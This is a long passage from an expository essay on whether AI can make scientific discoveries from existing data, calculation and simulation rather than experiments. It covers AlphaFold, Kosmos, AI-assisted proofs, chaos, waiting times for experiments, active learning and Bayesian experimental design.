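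Zahavy's argument is therefore stronger as an account of what current language models lack than as a limit on what anyone could infer from data. Einstein's elevator was a thought experiment. Zahavy similarly proposes a simulated world in which an AI could, for example, cut the elevator's cable and see what happens.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A system can also have all the data it needs and still fail to learn the law that produced them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples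 to predict the other forces correctly.

The model predicted the forces incorrectly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best summarised its predictions, they found a different one for each sample of planetary systems, and none was Newton's law of gravity. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that the researchers tested five types of predictive model, and that the match with the true rules got worse as the systems became more complex.

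The model could not have worked out the full force on a planet from its orbit, because a light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. But orbits do show the planet's acceleration, and the model's formulas also missed that this falls with the square of the distance, which Kepler and Newton worked out from far fewer observations.

This probably happened because training rewarded the model only for predicting the next position, which it could do well with a different rule of thumb for each kind of system. One general law would have been shorter, but the training did not reward short explanations. Programs built to look for simple rules have done better. Zahavy mentions the AI Physicist, a 2019 program by Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark that rediscovered conservation laws from simulated trajectories. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, wants researchers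 to judge AI systems by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as the accuracy of their predictions.

### Findings from other people's experiments

Most of the successes come from systems that worked on the results of experiments. The best early example, from 1986, did not need AI. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two groups of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and relaxes blood vessels. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood, sticky platelets and constricted vessels. Swanson, who had no laboratory, suggested that fish oil might help these patients.

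In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Among patients with Raynaud's alone, those on fish oil could tolerate cold for longer before an attack. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not improve. Swanson had drawn the connection entirely from other researchers' data, but it took a trial to show that it held for some patients and not for others. He later used the same method to link migraine with magnesium, and helped to write software that searches for such connections.

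AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Kohli (2026), in an essay on his research at the company, counts this problem among the hardest bottlenecks in science. The program learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. Experimenters had worked out each one, most often by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays through it.

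AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from many species. Where two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives only if the other changes too, so positions that vary together are probably close together. Nobody intervened to produce this record. AlphaFold depends on it, and the program's accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

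AlphaFold added a general way to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and Google DeepMind has used it to predict more than 200 million structures. Its main test was a 2020 contest on proteins whose structures laboratories had solved but not yet published. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, and the next best entry's was 2.8. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with structures in the archive. The median difference was about 1 ångström, against 0.6 between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. They concluded that the predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but do not replace them. Like the orbit model, AlphaFold can be very accurate without containing a theory. It predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the protein folds into it.

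Language models can look for connections like Swanson's across millions of papers, but a model that goes beyond what it has read will produce falsehoods as well as discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from a theory of hallucination that treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, then adds the structure of a scientific field, which makes some more plausible than others. In tests on two families of models, models consistently made more discoveries when a higher proportion of the facts in their training data appeared only once. In the original theory, the same proportion predicts how often a model will make things up.

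Kosmos, a system from the American company Edison Scientific, works on a dataset that a scientist supplies. For up to 12 hours it writes and runs analysis programs, searches the literature and proposes what to examine next, then writes a report. In the company's own 2025 evaluation, independent scientists checked 102 statements from these reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those from the literature, but 57.9% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation, an uncertain figure because there were only 19 of them. Kosmos was therefore weakest at the kind of step that Swanson took.

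Edison lists seven discoveries that Kosmos made from data people had collected. Three are the most convincing because other scientists had already reached the same results independently, in manuscripts Kosmos had not consulted. The other four were new claims. For one of them, Kosmos used inherited gene variants as an instrument, much like the gym lottery in the exercise example, and concluded that higher blood levels of an enzyme called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. This holds only if the variants affect the heart through that enzyme alone, and a trial that raised SOD2 directly would be a much stronger test.

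Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a set of programs built on the company's Gemini language model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its best-known result is an explanation of why the same pieces of parasitic DNA turn up in very different bacteria. José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London had already found the answer but not published it. The pieces build their own shells and take tails from viruses that infect bacteria, and tails from different viruses let them enter different species. Given the question and some background, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days.

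The group's experiments had already confirmed the answer, so the test was fair in that respect. But published work already contained most of the answer. The title of the group's own 2023 paper reported that such pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. The co-scientist suggested that the tails come from a wide range of viruses, which was a good guess but a small step beyond that finding. The researchers took years to reach the same answer partly because they had to rule out the alternatives.

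The co-scientist also proposed drug targets for liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Researchers at Stanford tested drugs against three of these targets on laboratory-grown human liver tissue, and drugs against two of them reduced the scarring. This is encouraging, but experts had chosen which proposals to test, so the result does not show how accurate the system's hypotheses are in general.

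According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its AI model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. In the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen said they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude. If so, the group supplied much of the data, and Claude contributed only the conclusions they had not already reached. Both Anthropic and the group have a stake in the credit. A complete, dated record of what the group gave Claude would show how much was left for it to discover.

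## How far can calculation and simulation replace experiments?

Kosmos, the co-scientist and AlphaFold drew new conclusions from existing measurements. A computer can also predict unmeasured results by working out what known rules imply. How many experiments this replaces depends on whether scientists know the rules and how much computing it takes to apply them.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians do not need experiments, because theorems follow from axioms by logic alone. Examples can make a general claim plausible but cannot prove it. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the claim that a function describing how the prime numbers are spread along the number line equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Researchers had used computers to check more than ten trillion zeros and found no exception, but mathematicians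 still regarded the question as open.

Computers can also check proofs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes each step as code, and the software rejects any step that does not follow. An AI system can therefore try thousands of arguments, keep one that passes, and learn from the results, much as game-playing programs improve by playing against themselves. Few sciences provide feedback this fast, inexpensive and reliable.

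This helped AI systems make rapid progress in 2026. In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In November mathematicians still said the proof appeared correct but had not been fully vetted, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

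On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. It withdrew three a day later because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 more. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, but a company representative said about half went out without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formal proof.

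The Riemann hypothesis is the best-checked case. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof developed with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody also has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers had checked both the proof and the statement within a day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement came from Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had already vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several separate programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

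The volunteers certified only the original hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims a more general version. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes equations. At the time, the proof of that result depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

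Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the proof, and by early December no journal had published a complete account that people could follow (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. Like the criterion of understanding that Krenn and Champion use, this is a good reason to want a better proof, but it does not make the theorem any less certain.

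Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, argues that pure computation cannot discover every truth about nature, partly because Gödel proved that formal systems are incomplete. Gödel's theorem gives this claim little support, because the statements it leaves unprovable are mathematical and no laboratory could settle them either. The harder problem for pure computation is that a theorem about a physical equation describes only the equation. Alpöge and Buckmaster claim that, according to the Navier–Stokes equations, a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Real water, which consists of molecules, cannot do this, so if they are right, the equations must stop describing the water at some point.

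### Known laws that take too long to compute

Physicists know the rules of ordinary chemistry. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in atoms and molecules, so in principle it determines which substances react and which conduct electricity, but it is difficult to solve.

A program that describes one electron on a coarse grid, with ten points in each of three directions, has to store a number for each of 10³ positions. Two electrons repel each other, so the chance of finding one in a particular place depends on where the other is, and the program needs a number for every pair of positions, or 10⁶. For N electrons it needs 10³ᴺ. One sodium and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, which makes 10⁸⁴ numbers, or more than 10⁵⁴ if the program stores each arrangement only once because electrons are interchangeable. Even the smaller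 total is more than the number of atoms in the Earth, which is about 10⁵⁰.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes one number per grid point however many electrons there are. But nobody knows the exact formula for part of the energy that comes from the electrons' effects on one another. The simplest substitute, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform cloud. A more accurate method, GW, models the interactions in more detail.

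The computing time for LDA grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and the time for GW grows roughly as the fourth power. If a supercomputer takes one minute to apply LDA to 100 electrons, and a hundred times as long to apply GW to them, the times grow as follows.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

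Even GW is not exact. Physicists often test these methods on the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. The width of the gap sets the colour of an LED. LDA often gets this width wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, the most thorough version of GW was off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Physicists have since refined the method, but they still cannot guarantee 1% accuracy for every material.

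A calculation can replace an experiment only if its error is smaller than the difference that matters, and in chemistry that difference can be very small. The speed of a reaction is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the energy barrier the molecules must cross, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole, so an error of 5.7 kilojoules per mole in the barrier, less than 2% of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond, changes the predicted speed tenfold.

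titotal, who does such calculations professionally, argues from them that knowing the laws of physics is very different from being able to use them. An AI that can read the internet doesn't need to deduce relativity from an apple, because it can look the theory up. But no law of nature guarantees that every useful prediction is possible in a practical amount of computing time, however clever the program. titotal applies this to a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which a superintelligence designs molecular machines that work almost at the first attempt. Several of the steps, titotal guesses, would be impossible to get right without experiments.

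Some critics replied that a problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases people care about. Computer scientists know of no fast method that always finds the shortest route through a list of cities, but a particular list may be easy, and a slightly longer route is usually good enough. An AI might also avoid the hard calculation. titotal argued that an AI could not reliably guess a person's password from a week of chat, and a critic answered that it could look for a bug in the computer instead. titotal replied that anyone who relies on such a way around the calculation has to show that it exists. Both points seem right. Complexity theory cannot prove that a superintelligence would fail at a practical task, but it undermines the assumption that one must succeed.

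Other critics pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures even though calculating how a protein folds from the laws of physics also takes an enormous amount of computation. titotal answered that AlphaFold's success is weak evidence about band gaps, because different problems have different limits. AlphaFold also learned from structures that experimenters had already worked out, so it mostly replaces new experiments with old ones. Programs that learn from approximate calculations instead will usually inherit the errors in those calculations. Quantum computers may eventually solve some of these problems with much less computation, although nobody yet knows how many.

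Calculation more often reduces the number of experiments than replaces them all. A chemist looking for a new material can use a quick, rough calculation to discard 90% of thousands of candidates, apply a slower, more accurate one to the rest, and make only the last few in the laboratory. Errors matter less here because the calculations only have to rank the candidates roughly.

Even a perfect calculation would need the right inputs. The band gap of a particular piece of silicon depends on its temperature, pressure and impurities, and somebody has to measure these because the equation does not contain them.

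### Chaos

In *chaotic* systems, small errors grow exponentially, so even very good measurements are soon of little use for prediction. Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, note that after about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather worse than the historical average for the place and season does.

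A simple example shows why better instruments help so little. Suppose a forecaster's measurements today have an error of 1%, errors double every day and a half, and a forecast is useless once its error reaches 100%. After t days the error is

1% × 2^(t/1.5)

If a 1% error in a weather forecast doubles every day and a half, it reaches 100% after log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings, or about ten days. Making the initial measurements twice as accurate delays this by a day and a half. Making them a thousand times as accurate delays it by about 15 days, and a million times as accurate by about 30. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because small errors grow faster than large ones.

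Quantum mechanics also limits how far instruments can improve, because it sets a minimum uncertainty for the position and speed of every particle. In a system whose errors double every second, an uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would grow to a metre in about 33 seconds. Heninger and Johnson conclude that no amount of intelligence can predict such a system for long. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable in this way, but they regard the question as partly unsolved.

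Averages often remain predictable. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a given day next March, but we know from records how much rain usually falls in March. Averages can also become unpredictable if the pattern itself changes chaotically, or if the system can settle into several different patterns depending on how it starts.

Experiments don't remove the limit on long-range prediction. Regular measurements do help, because a forecaster can start each morning from the current state of the atmosphere instead of extrapolating from last month's. An oracle would also need new observations, but it would not need to act. Someone who can act may not need long-range prediction. A person balancing a broom on her palm does not know where it will lean in a minute, but she keeps it upright by correcting each small tilt.

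### When nobody knows the rules

A simulator calculates the consequences of the rules it was given. A simulation of the Solar System built on Newton's laws will never produce the extra advance of Mercury's perihelion, no matter how long it runs or how clever the program studying it is. An astronomer can discover the discrepancy only by comparing the simulation with observations.

Zahavy's simulated elevator has the same weakness. When the AI cuts the cable, a passenger will float only if the programmer has made gravity accelerate all objects equally, which is the fact behind the equivalence principle. The AI could learn a lot by noticing what the programmer put in, but it could not find out whether real elevators behave the same way.

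Duraisamy adds that simulations introduce their own biases. He gives the example of Michael Faraday, who discovered by experiment that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current. Faraday could not have deduced this from James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which did not exist yet. A simulator based on the physics of the 1820s would have left the effect out.

Simulation works well where people know the main rules and are unsure only about the details. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* mentions AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes in simulation alone. Engineers understand how a robot's limbs move, but they may not know exactly how slippery the floor will be. They can vary the friction during training so the robot learns to cope with any likely value. This doesn't help with an effect nobody thought to include in the simulation.

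The problem is harder in fundamental physics. A physicist writing for the science blogging site Science 2.0 notes that researchers already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity, such as string theory, but no experimental evidence to choose between them. An AI might produce a better candidate, check that it agrees with existing measurements, and work out which observations would distinguish the candidates. But if the only test needed a particle accelerator as wide as the Earth's orbit, the physicist would not call the theory testable. He sees no fundamental reason why AI systems could not run experiments themselves, though somebody would still have to build the equipment.

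### How long would a superhuman scientist have to wait?

Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". In his view, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and research on ageing has to wait for living things to age. He expects a superhuman AI to speed up discovery, but not to make discoveries the moment it appears.

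Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans (such as the rules for clinical trials), and physical laws. The speed of the outside world matters because cells take time to divide, for example, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, but not around the laws of physics.

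Simple arithmetic shows how much waiting matters. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which 30% is waiting for experiments and the rest is thinking. If the thinking becomes k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/k)

Thinking ten times as fast makes the project 2.7 times as fast, and thinking a thousand times as fast makes it 3.3 times as fast. Even instant thinking would make it only 1/0.3, or about 3.33, times as fast, because the three years of waiting remain.

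But waits can overlap. Suppose the three years consist of twelve three-month experiments. If none depends on another, a laboratory can run them all at once and finish the project in three months, 40 times as fast as before. If each depends on the result of the one before, the laboratory can still save time by starting a version of the next experiment for each possible result. With two possible results per experiment, covering three steps means starting seven experiments at once: the first, both versions of the second and all four versions of the third. After three months, the scientists keep the three relevant experiments and ignore the rest.

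| Steps planned ahead | Experiments in total | Waiting time | Speed-up with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 years | 3.3 times |
| 2 | 18 | 18 months | 6.7 times |
| 3 | 28 | 1 year | 10 times |
| 4 | 45 | 9 months | 13 times |
| 6 | 126 | 6 months | 20 times |
| 12 | 4,095 | 3 months | 40 times |

The first few steps require few experiments, but the number soon becomes unmanageable. The method also fails when one experiment supplies the material for the next, as when a geneticist must wait for the first generation of mice to be born before breeding the second.

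In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways to reduce the waiting. One is to realise that old observations already contain the answer, as those of Mercury's orbit did for relativity. If reanalysing old results made half the experiments in the example unnecessary, the limit would rise from 3.3 to 6.7 times.

They also suggest finding a faster test that is just as reliable. This is harder in medicine, where the fast test usually measures something that is only correlated with the outcome. Hormone therapy improved women's cholesterol levels, which doctors can measure within weeks, but the Women's Health Initiative found no protection against heart disease.

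Another suggestion is to run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. If each test is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of eleven tests is right about 99% of the time. But adding more tests doesn't remove a flaw they all share. For example, tests on mouse cells alone can't show how human cells differ from mouse cells, however many are run.

A scientist can also change many things in one experiment and work out their separate effects afterwards, for example by randomising many variables at once to find their causal links. This approach suits a mind that finds analysis easy. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could build better experimental tools, such as a single bacterium that makes all the drugs the AI wants to test, so it would have to place only one order with a laboratory.

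Finally, a designer can sometimes skip the test by building something that works whichever theory is true. This is possible only if the true theory is among those the designer has thought of. The GPS case, which Yudkowsky and Soares give as an example, was closer to an experiment. They say the satellites had one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not, but a test satellite launched in 1977 instead carried a correction for relativity that could be switched on from the ground. Engineers left the correction off for about 20 days, measured how fast the clock ran, and found that it closely matched Einstein's prediction.

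Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that clever people can shrink such bottlenecks. The project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with better methods and equipment. But sequencing is easier to speed up than some experiments, because laboratories can read different stretches of DNA at the same time. A trial of whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes five years, however many patients take part.

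Amodei expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual speed. By the formula above, this requires that at most a tenth of present research time be waiting that nobody can shorten, avoid or overlap. He and Kelly could both be right about different parts of biology. A laboratory can screen thousands of compounds against a protein in one batch, but a study of whether a treatment lets people live to 110 has to follow them for decades, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts lifespan.

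## How much does a learner gain by choosing its own data?

Slow experiments are less of a problem for a learner that needs fewer of them. Claim (b) is that a learner needs fewer if it chooses each experiment based on the results so far. Learning theorists have found that the reduction ranges from almost nothing to a factor of many thousands, depending on what the learner is looking for.

### The best case and the worst

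Suppose a protein stays dissolved at low salt concentrations and clumps at high ones. A chemist wants to find the concentration where this change happens, to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the test results come from random concentrations, most are wasted, because a result helps only if its concentration falls between the highest known to leave the protein dissolved and the lowest known to make it clump. After n random tests that gap is about 2/n wide, so guessing its midpoint gives an error of at most about 1/n, and the chemist needs on the order of 1,000 results.

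A chemist who chooses the concentrations can start at 0.5. If the protein clumps there, the turning point is lower, and she tests 0.25 next. Each test halves the range that could contain the turning point, so after ten tests it is 1/1,024 wide. This is a binary search, and its advantage over random data grows with the precision required. In his survey *Two faces of active learning*, Sanjoy Dasgupta points out that a binary search needs about 20 results where random data would need a million. The chemist does not have to mix the solutions herself. Given 1,000 ready-made samples in order of concentration, she can find the turning point by testing ten.

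Now suppose the protein forms crystals only within an unknown band of concentrations 0.001 wide. The scale holds 1,000 such bands, and a failed test rules out only one. Random tests take 1,000 attempts on average to hit the right band. A chemist who never tests the same band twice takes about 500, so choosing halves the number of tests. Dasgupta proves in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that no strategy can do much better, because even a fifty-fifty chance of finding the right band requires testing about half of them.

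The difficulty comes from the band's width. If the band were 0.1 wide, it would take about ten random tests to hit it and about ten more to find each end by binary search, or about 30 in all.

### What decides which case applies

Steve Hanneke introduced the *disagreement coefficient*, a number that separates the easy problems from the hard ones. It is based on the answers that are nearly right, meaning that they misjudge at most a small share r of cases. The coefficient is the share of cases on which at least two of these answers disagree, divided by r, at whichever r makes this ratio largest.

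For the clumping protein, the nearly right turning points lie within r of the true one. They differ only on the concentrations in that range, which make up a share 2r of the total, so the coefficient is 2. For the narrow band, an answer that puts an extremely thin band in the wrong place is wrong about little more than 0.001 of all concentrations, so it counts as nearly right. Because that thin band could be anywhere, the nearly right answers differ somewhere on every concentration, and the coefficient is about 1,000.

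If no test result is ever wrong, the number of chosen tests grows at most roughly in proportion to the coefficient times the logarithm of the precision. This bound is for a simple learner that tests any case on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. A learner that looks for the most informative case can sometimes do far better. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives an example that, for 1,024 hypotheses, has 1,024 cases that each single out one hypothesis and ten more whose answers spell out the number of the true hypothesis in binary. The simple learner uses nearly all its tests on the first 1,024 cases, because the hypotheses disagree about those too. A learner that always picks the case that divides the remaining hypotheses most evenly goes straight to the other ten.

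### Making up cases

So far the learner has picked from cases that already exist. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares such a learner with one that can make up any case. The extra freedom does not help for narrow bands, but it makes an exponential difference for some other problems.

Suppose a straight line separates positive from negative cases in a plane, and every natural case lies on a circle. If the line cuts off a slice with 0.001 of the circle, a learner that can ask only about points on the circle faces the narrow-band problem again. But it could ask about points very far outside the circle. On that scale the line passes almost through the circle's centre, so about half of all directions from the centre lie on each side. A binary search over directions finds where the answers change in a dozen or so questions, and the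 slice lies a quarter-turn from there.

| What the learner is looking for | Random cases | Chosen from natural cases | Made-up cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A turning point, to within 0.001 | about 1,000 | about 10 | about 10 |
| A band 0.1 wide, to within 0.001 | about 1,000 | about 30 | about 30 |
| A band 0.001 wide | about 1,000 | about 500 | about 500 |
| A line that cuts 0.001 off a circle | about 1,000 | about 500 | about 12 |

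The distant points are useful only if the straight line continues that far. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) proves that, when labels are unreliable, a learner of such rules cannot avoid the queries needed to find a rare class, even if it can ask about made-up cases. A rule that is nearly right about ordinary cases may be entirely wrong about cases that never occur, so answers from far outside the circle are no longer a safe guide to the cases inside it.

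The learner's questions also have to be answerable. Wang and Dughmi note that researchers have often thought made-up cases impractical because they can be unnatural or hard to interpret. For example, a person may be unable to tell whether a computer-generated smudge is a 3 or an 8. This is less of a problem in a laboratory, where a mixture that nobody has made before will still either clump or stay dissolved.

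### What noise does to the gain

Occasional errors do little harm if they are independent. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, the chemist can run each of her ten tests seven times and go with the majority result. This takes 70 tests and keeps the chance that any of the ten majority results is wrong below 3%.

Choosing helps less when the errors cluster around the turning point. Measurement error causes this, because a sample that should be just above the turning point may really be just below it. A binary search soon concentrates on these samples, where a result is hardly better than a coin toss. Castro and Nowak calculated in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* that if the chance of clumping rises in a straight line through 50%, the learner's extra error, compared with the best possible rule, can fall as 1/n after n chosen tests, but only as 1/n^(2/3) after n random ones. Ignoring constant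 factors, reaching an extra error of 0.001 takes 1,000 chosen tests or about 32,000 random ones. The saving is no longer exponential. As the curve gets flatter near 50%, both rates approach 1/√n, and the advantage of choosing shrinks to almost nothing.

In the hardest setting, even the best rule available to the learner is wrong about some share ν of cases, and its errors can follow any pattern. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that choosing data cannot, in general, do significantly better than random data here. Later that year, Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that choosing always does better, at least in the term that dominates the number of labels needed for high precision. That term is smaller than with random data by a factor proportional to ν, whatever the disagreement coefficient.

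These two conclusions differ less than they seem to. To find a turning point, a learner needs about ν/ε² random results to come within ε of the best rule's error rate, ν, but about ν²/ε² if it chooses its own data. With ε = 0.001 and a best rule that is wrong 5% of the time, that is 50,000 results against 2,500, or 20 times as many. If the best rule is wrong 30% of the time, it is 300,000 against 90,000, or only about three times as many.

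Noise also reduces the difference between easy and hard problems. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, found that under a standard kind of heavy noise, all families of rules with the same complexity need roughly the same number of chosen results. The learner then spends most of its tests averaging out noise and relatively few on searching. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) reports that exponential gains typically appear only when the rules are relatively simple and the noise is favourable.

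### How choosing can backfire

A learner that chooses its data badly can end up worse off than one that takes whatever comes. In an example from Dasgupta's survey, the cases fall into four clusters along a line, with 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the cases in each. The first cluster is negative, the second positive, the third negative in its left half and positive in its right half, and the fourth positive.

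The learner starts with a few random cases, which will probably all come from the two large clusters. It draws a boundary midway between them, inside the third cluster, and then asks only about cases close to its boundary. It settles in the middle of the third cluster and misjudges the whole of the second, an error of 5%. A boundary to the left of the second cluster would be wrong about only 2.5% of cases. Random data would eventually reveal this, but the learner never asks a question that could, even with unlimited tests.

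A scientist who runs experiments only where her theory's predictions are uncertain never tests the predictions that are confident but wrong. The remedy in Dasgupta's example is to keep every boundary that fits the results so far and to ask about any case on which those boundaries disagree. Castro and Nowak report that practical methods for choosing data often do well with a few labelled examples but fall behind random sampling as the number grows, apparently because the first few examples mislead them.

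### Scoring an experiment before running it

*Bayesian experimental design* uses the learner's current beliefs to work out in advance how much each possible experiment would teach it. The method goes back to a 1956 paper by the British statistician Dennis Lindley. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which for hypotheses with probabilities p is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment x is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result y:

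EIG(x) = H(now) − Σ_y P(y | x) H(after seeing y)

Suppose one of eight genes makes a bacterium resistant to an antibiotic, and a biologist has no idea which. She can knock out one gene and see whether the resistance disappears. There is a 1/8 chance that it does, which identifies the gene, and a 7/8 chance that it doesn't, which leaves seven candidates and lowers the entropy from 3 bits to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. The expected gain is 3 − (7/8 × 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits.

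Knocking out four genes at once leaves four suspects whatever happens. Their entropy is 2 bits, so the test yields exactly 1 bit, and three such tests identify the gene. Going one gene at a time would take between one and seven tests, and about 4.4 on average. (The biologist could even fix all three tests in advance, with the binary numbering that also works for causal graphs.)

The best test depends on what the learner already believes. If earlier work had made one gene as likely as the other seven together, knocking out that gene alone would yield 1 bit. Noise reduces the yield. The same formula can be rearranged as the unpredictability of the result minus the part due to noise. A coin toss is completely unpredictable but yields nothing, because knowing the gene would not make it more predictable. With all eight genes equally likely, a four-gene test that gave the wrong result 10% of the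 time would yield about 0.53 bits, slightly less than a perfect test of a single gene.

The same arithmetic explains why the narrow band is hard to find. The chemist needs about 10 bits to pick one band out of 1,000, but her first test yields only 0.01 bits because she can be almost certain it will fail. She cannot test 500 bands at once, the way the biologist tests 500 genes.

### Why the calculation is hard

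With eight genes and two possible results, the formula can be worked out by hand in a minute. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) applies the method to enzyme reactions, where the experimenter sets seven quantities, including temperature and acidity. Ten settings for each would make ten million possible experiments. Each hypothesis is an equation with unknown constants, so computing the probability it gives to a single result requires averaging over all the possible values of those constants. When the system also has hidden states that change over time, the program has to average over their possible histories as well. Murphy therefore uses a score that is quicker to compute, based on how much the candidate models disagree about the result.

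Planning several experiments ahead is harder still, since the best first test may only become useful after later ones. Price and Zhou discuss the strategy of always choosing the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. When answers are free of error, it needs at most about log N times as many questions as the best possible plan for N hypotheses. They prove that guaranteeing anything much better is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Approximations can also lose some of the benefit. In simulated physics tasks, Mandve and Fernando's *Explore, Then Commit* (2026) found that choosing measurements at random was competitive with scoring them by disagreement.

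### When the truth is not on the list

The formula considers only the hypotheses the learner has listed. Suppose a ninth gene, which the biologist never considered, causes the resistance. She knocks out four of her eight candidate genes, the resistance persists, and she concludes that one of the other four is responsible. She knocks out two of those, then one of the last two, and the resistance still persists. Bayes' rule now makes her certain that the eighth gene is responsible, although she has never knocked it out. The expected information gain of every further experiment is therefore zero, even for knocking out the eighth gene, which would expose the mistake.

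She can avoid this by adding "none of these" to the list at the start, with the same probability as each gene. After the same three results, the eighth gene and "none of these" would be equally likely, and knocking out the eighth gene would yield 1 bit. This works because "none of these" predicts that knocking out any of the eight genes will change nothing. In most of science, "something nobody has thought of" predicts nothing in particular, so a learner cannot use Bayes' rule to compare it with the alternatives.

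Murphy's program instead checks how well its best model predicts new results. If the errors are too large, it prompts a language model to propose more candidates. This can reveal that a hypothesis is missing, but only if the program runs an experiment whose result its best model predicts wrongly. The biologist's three tests all came out as the eighth-gene theory predicts.

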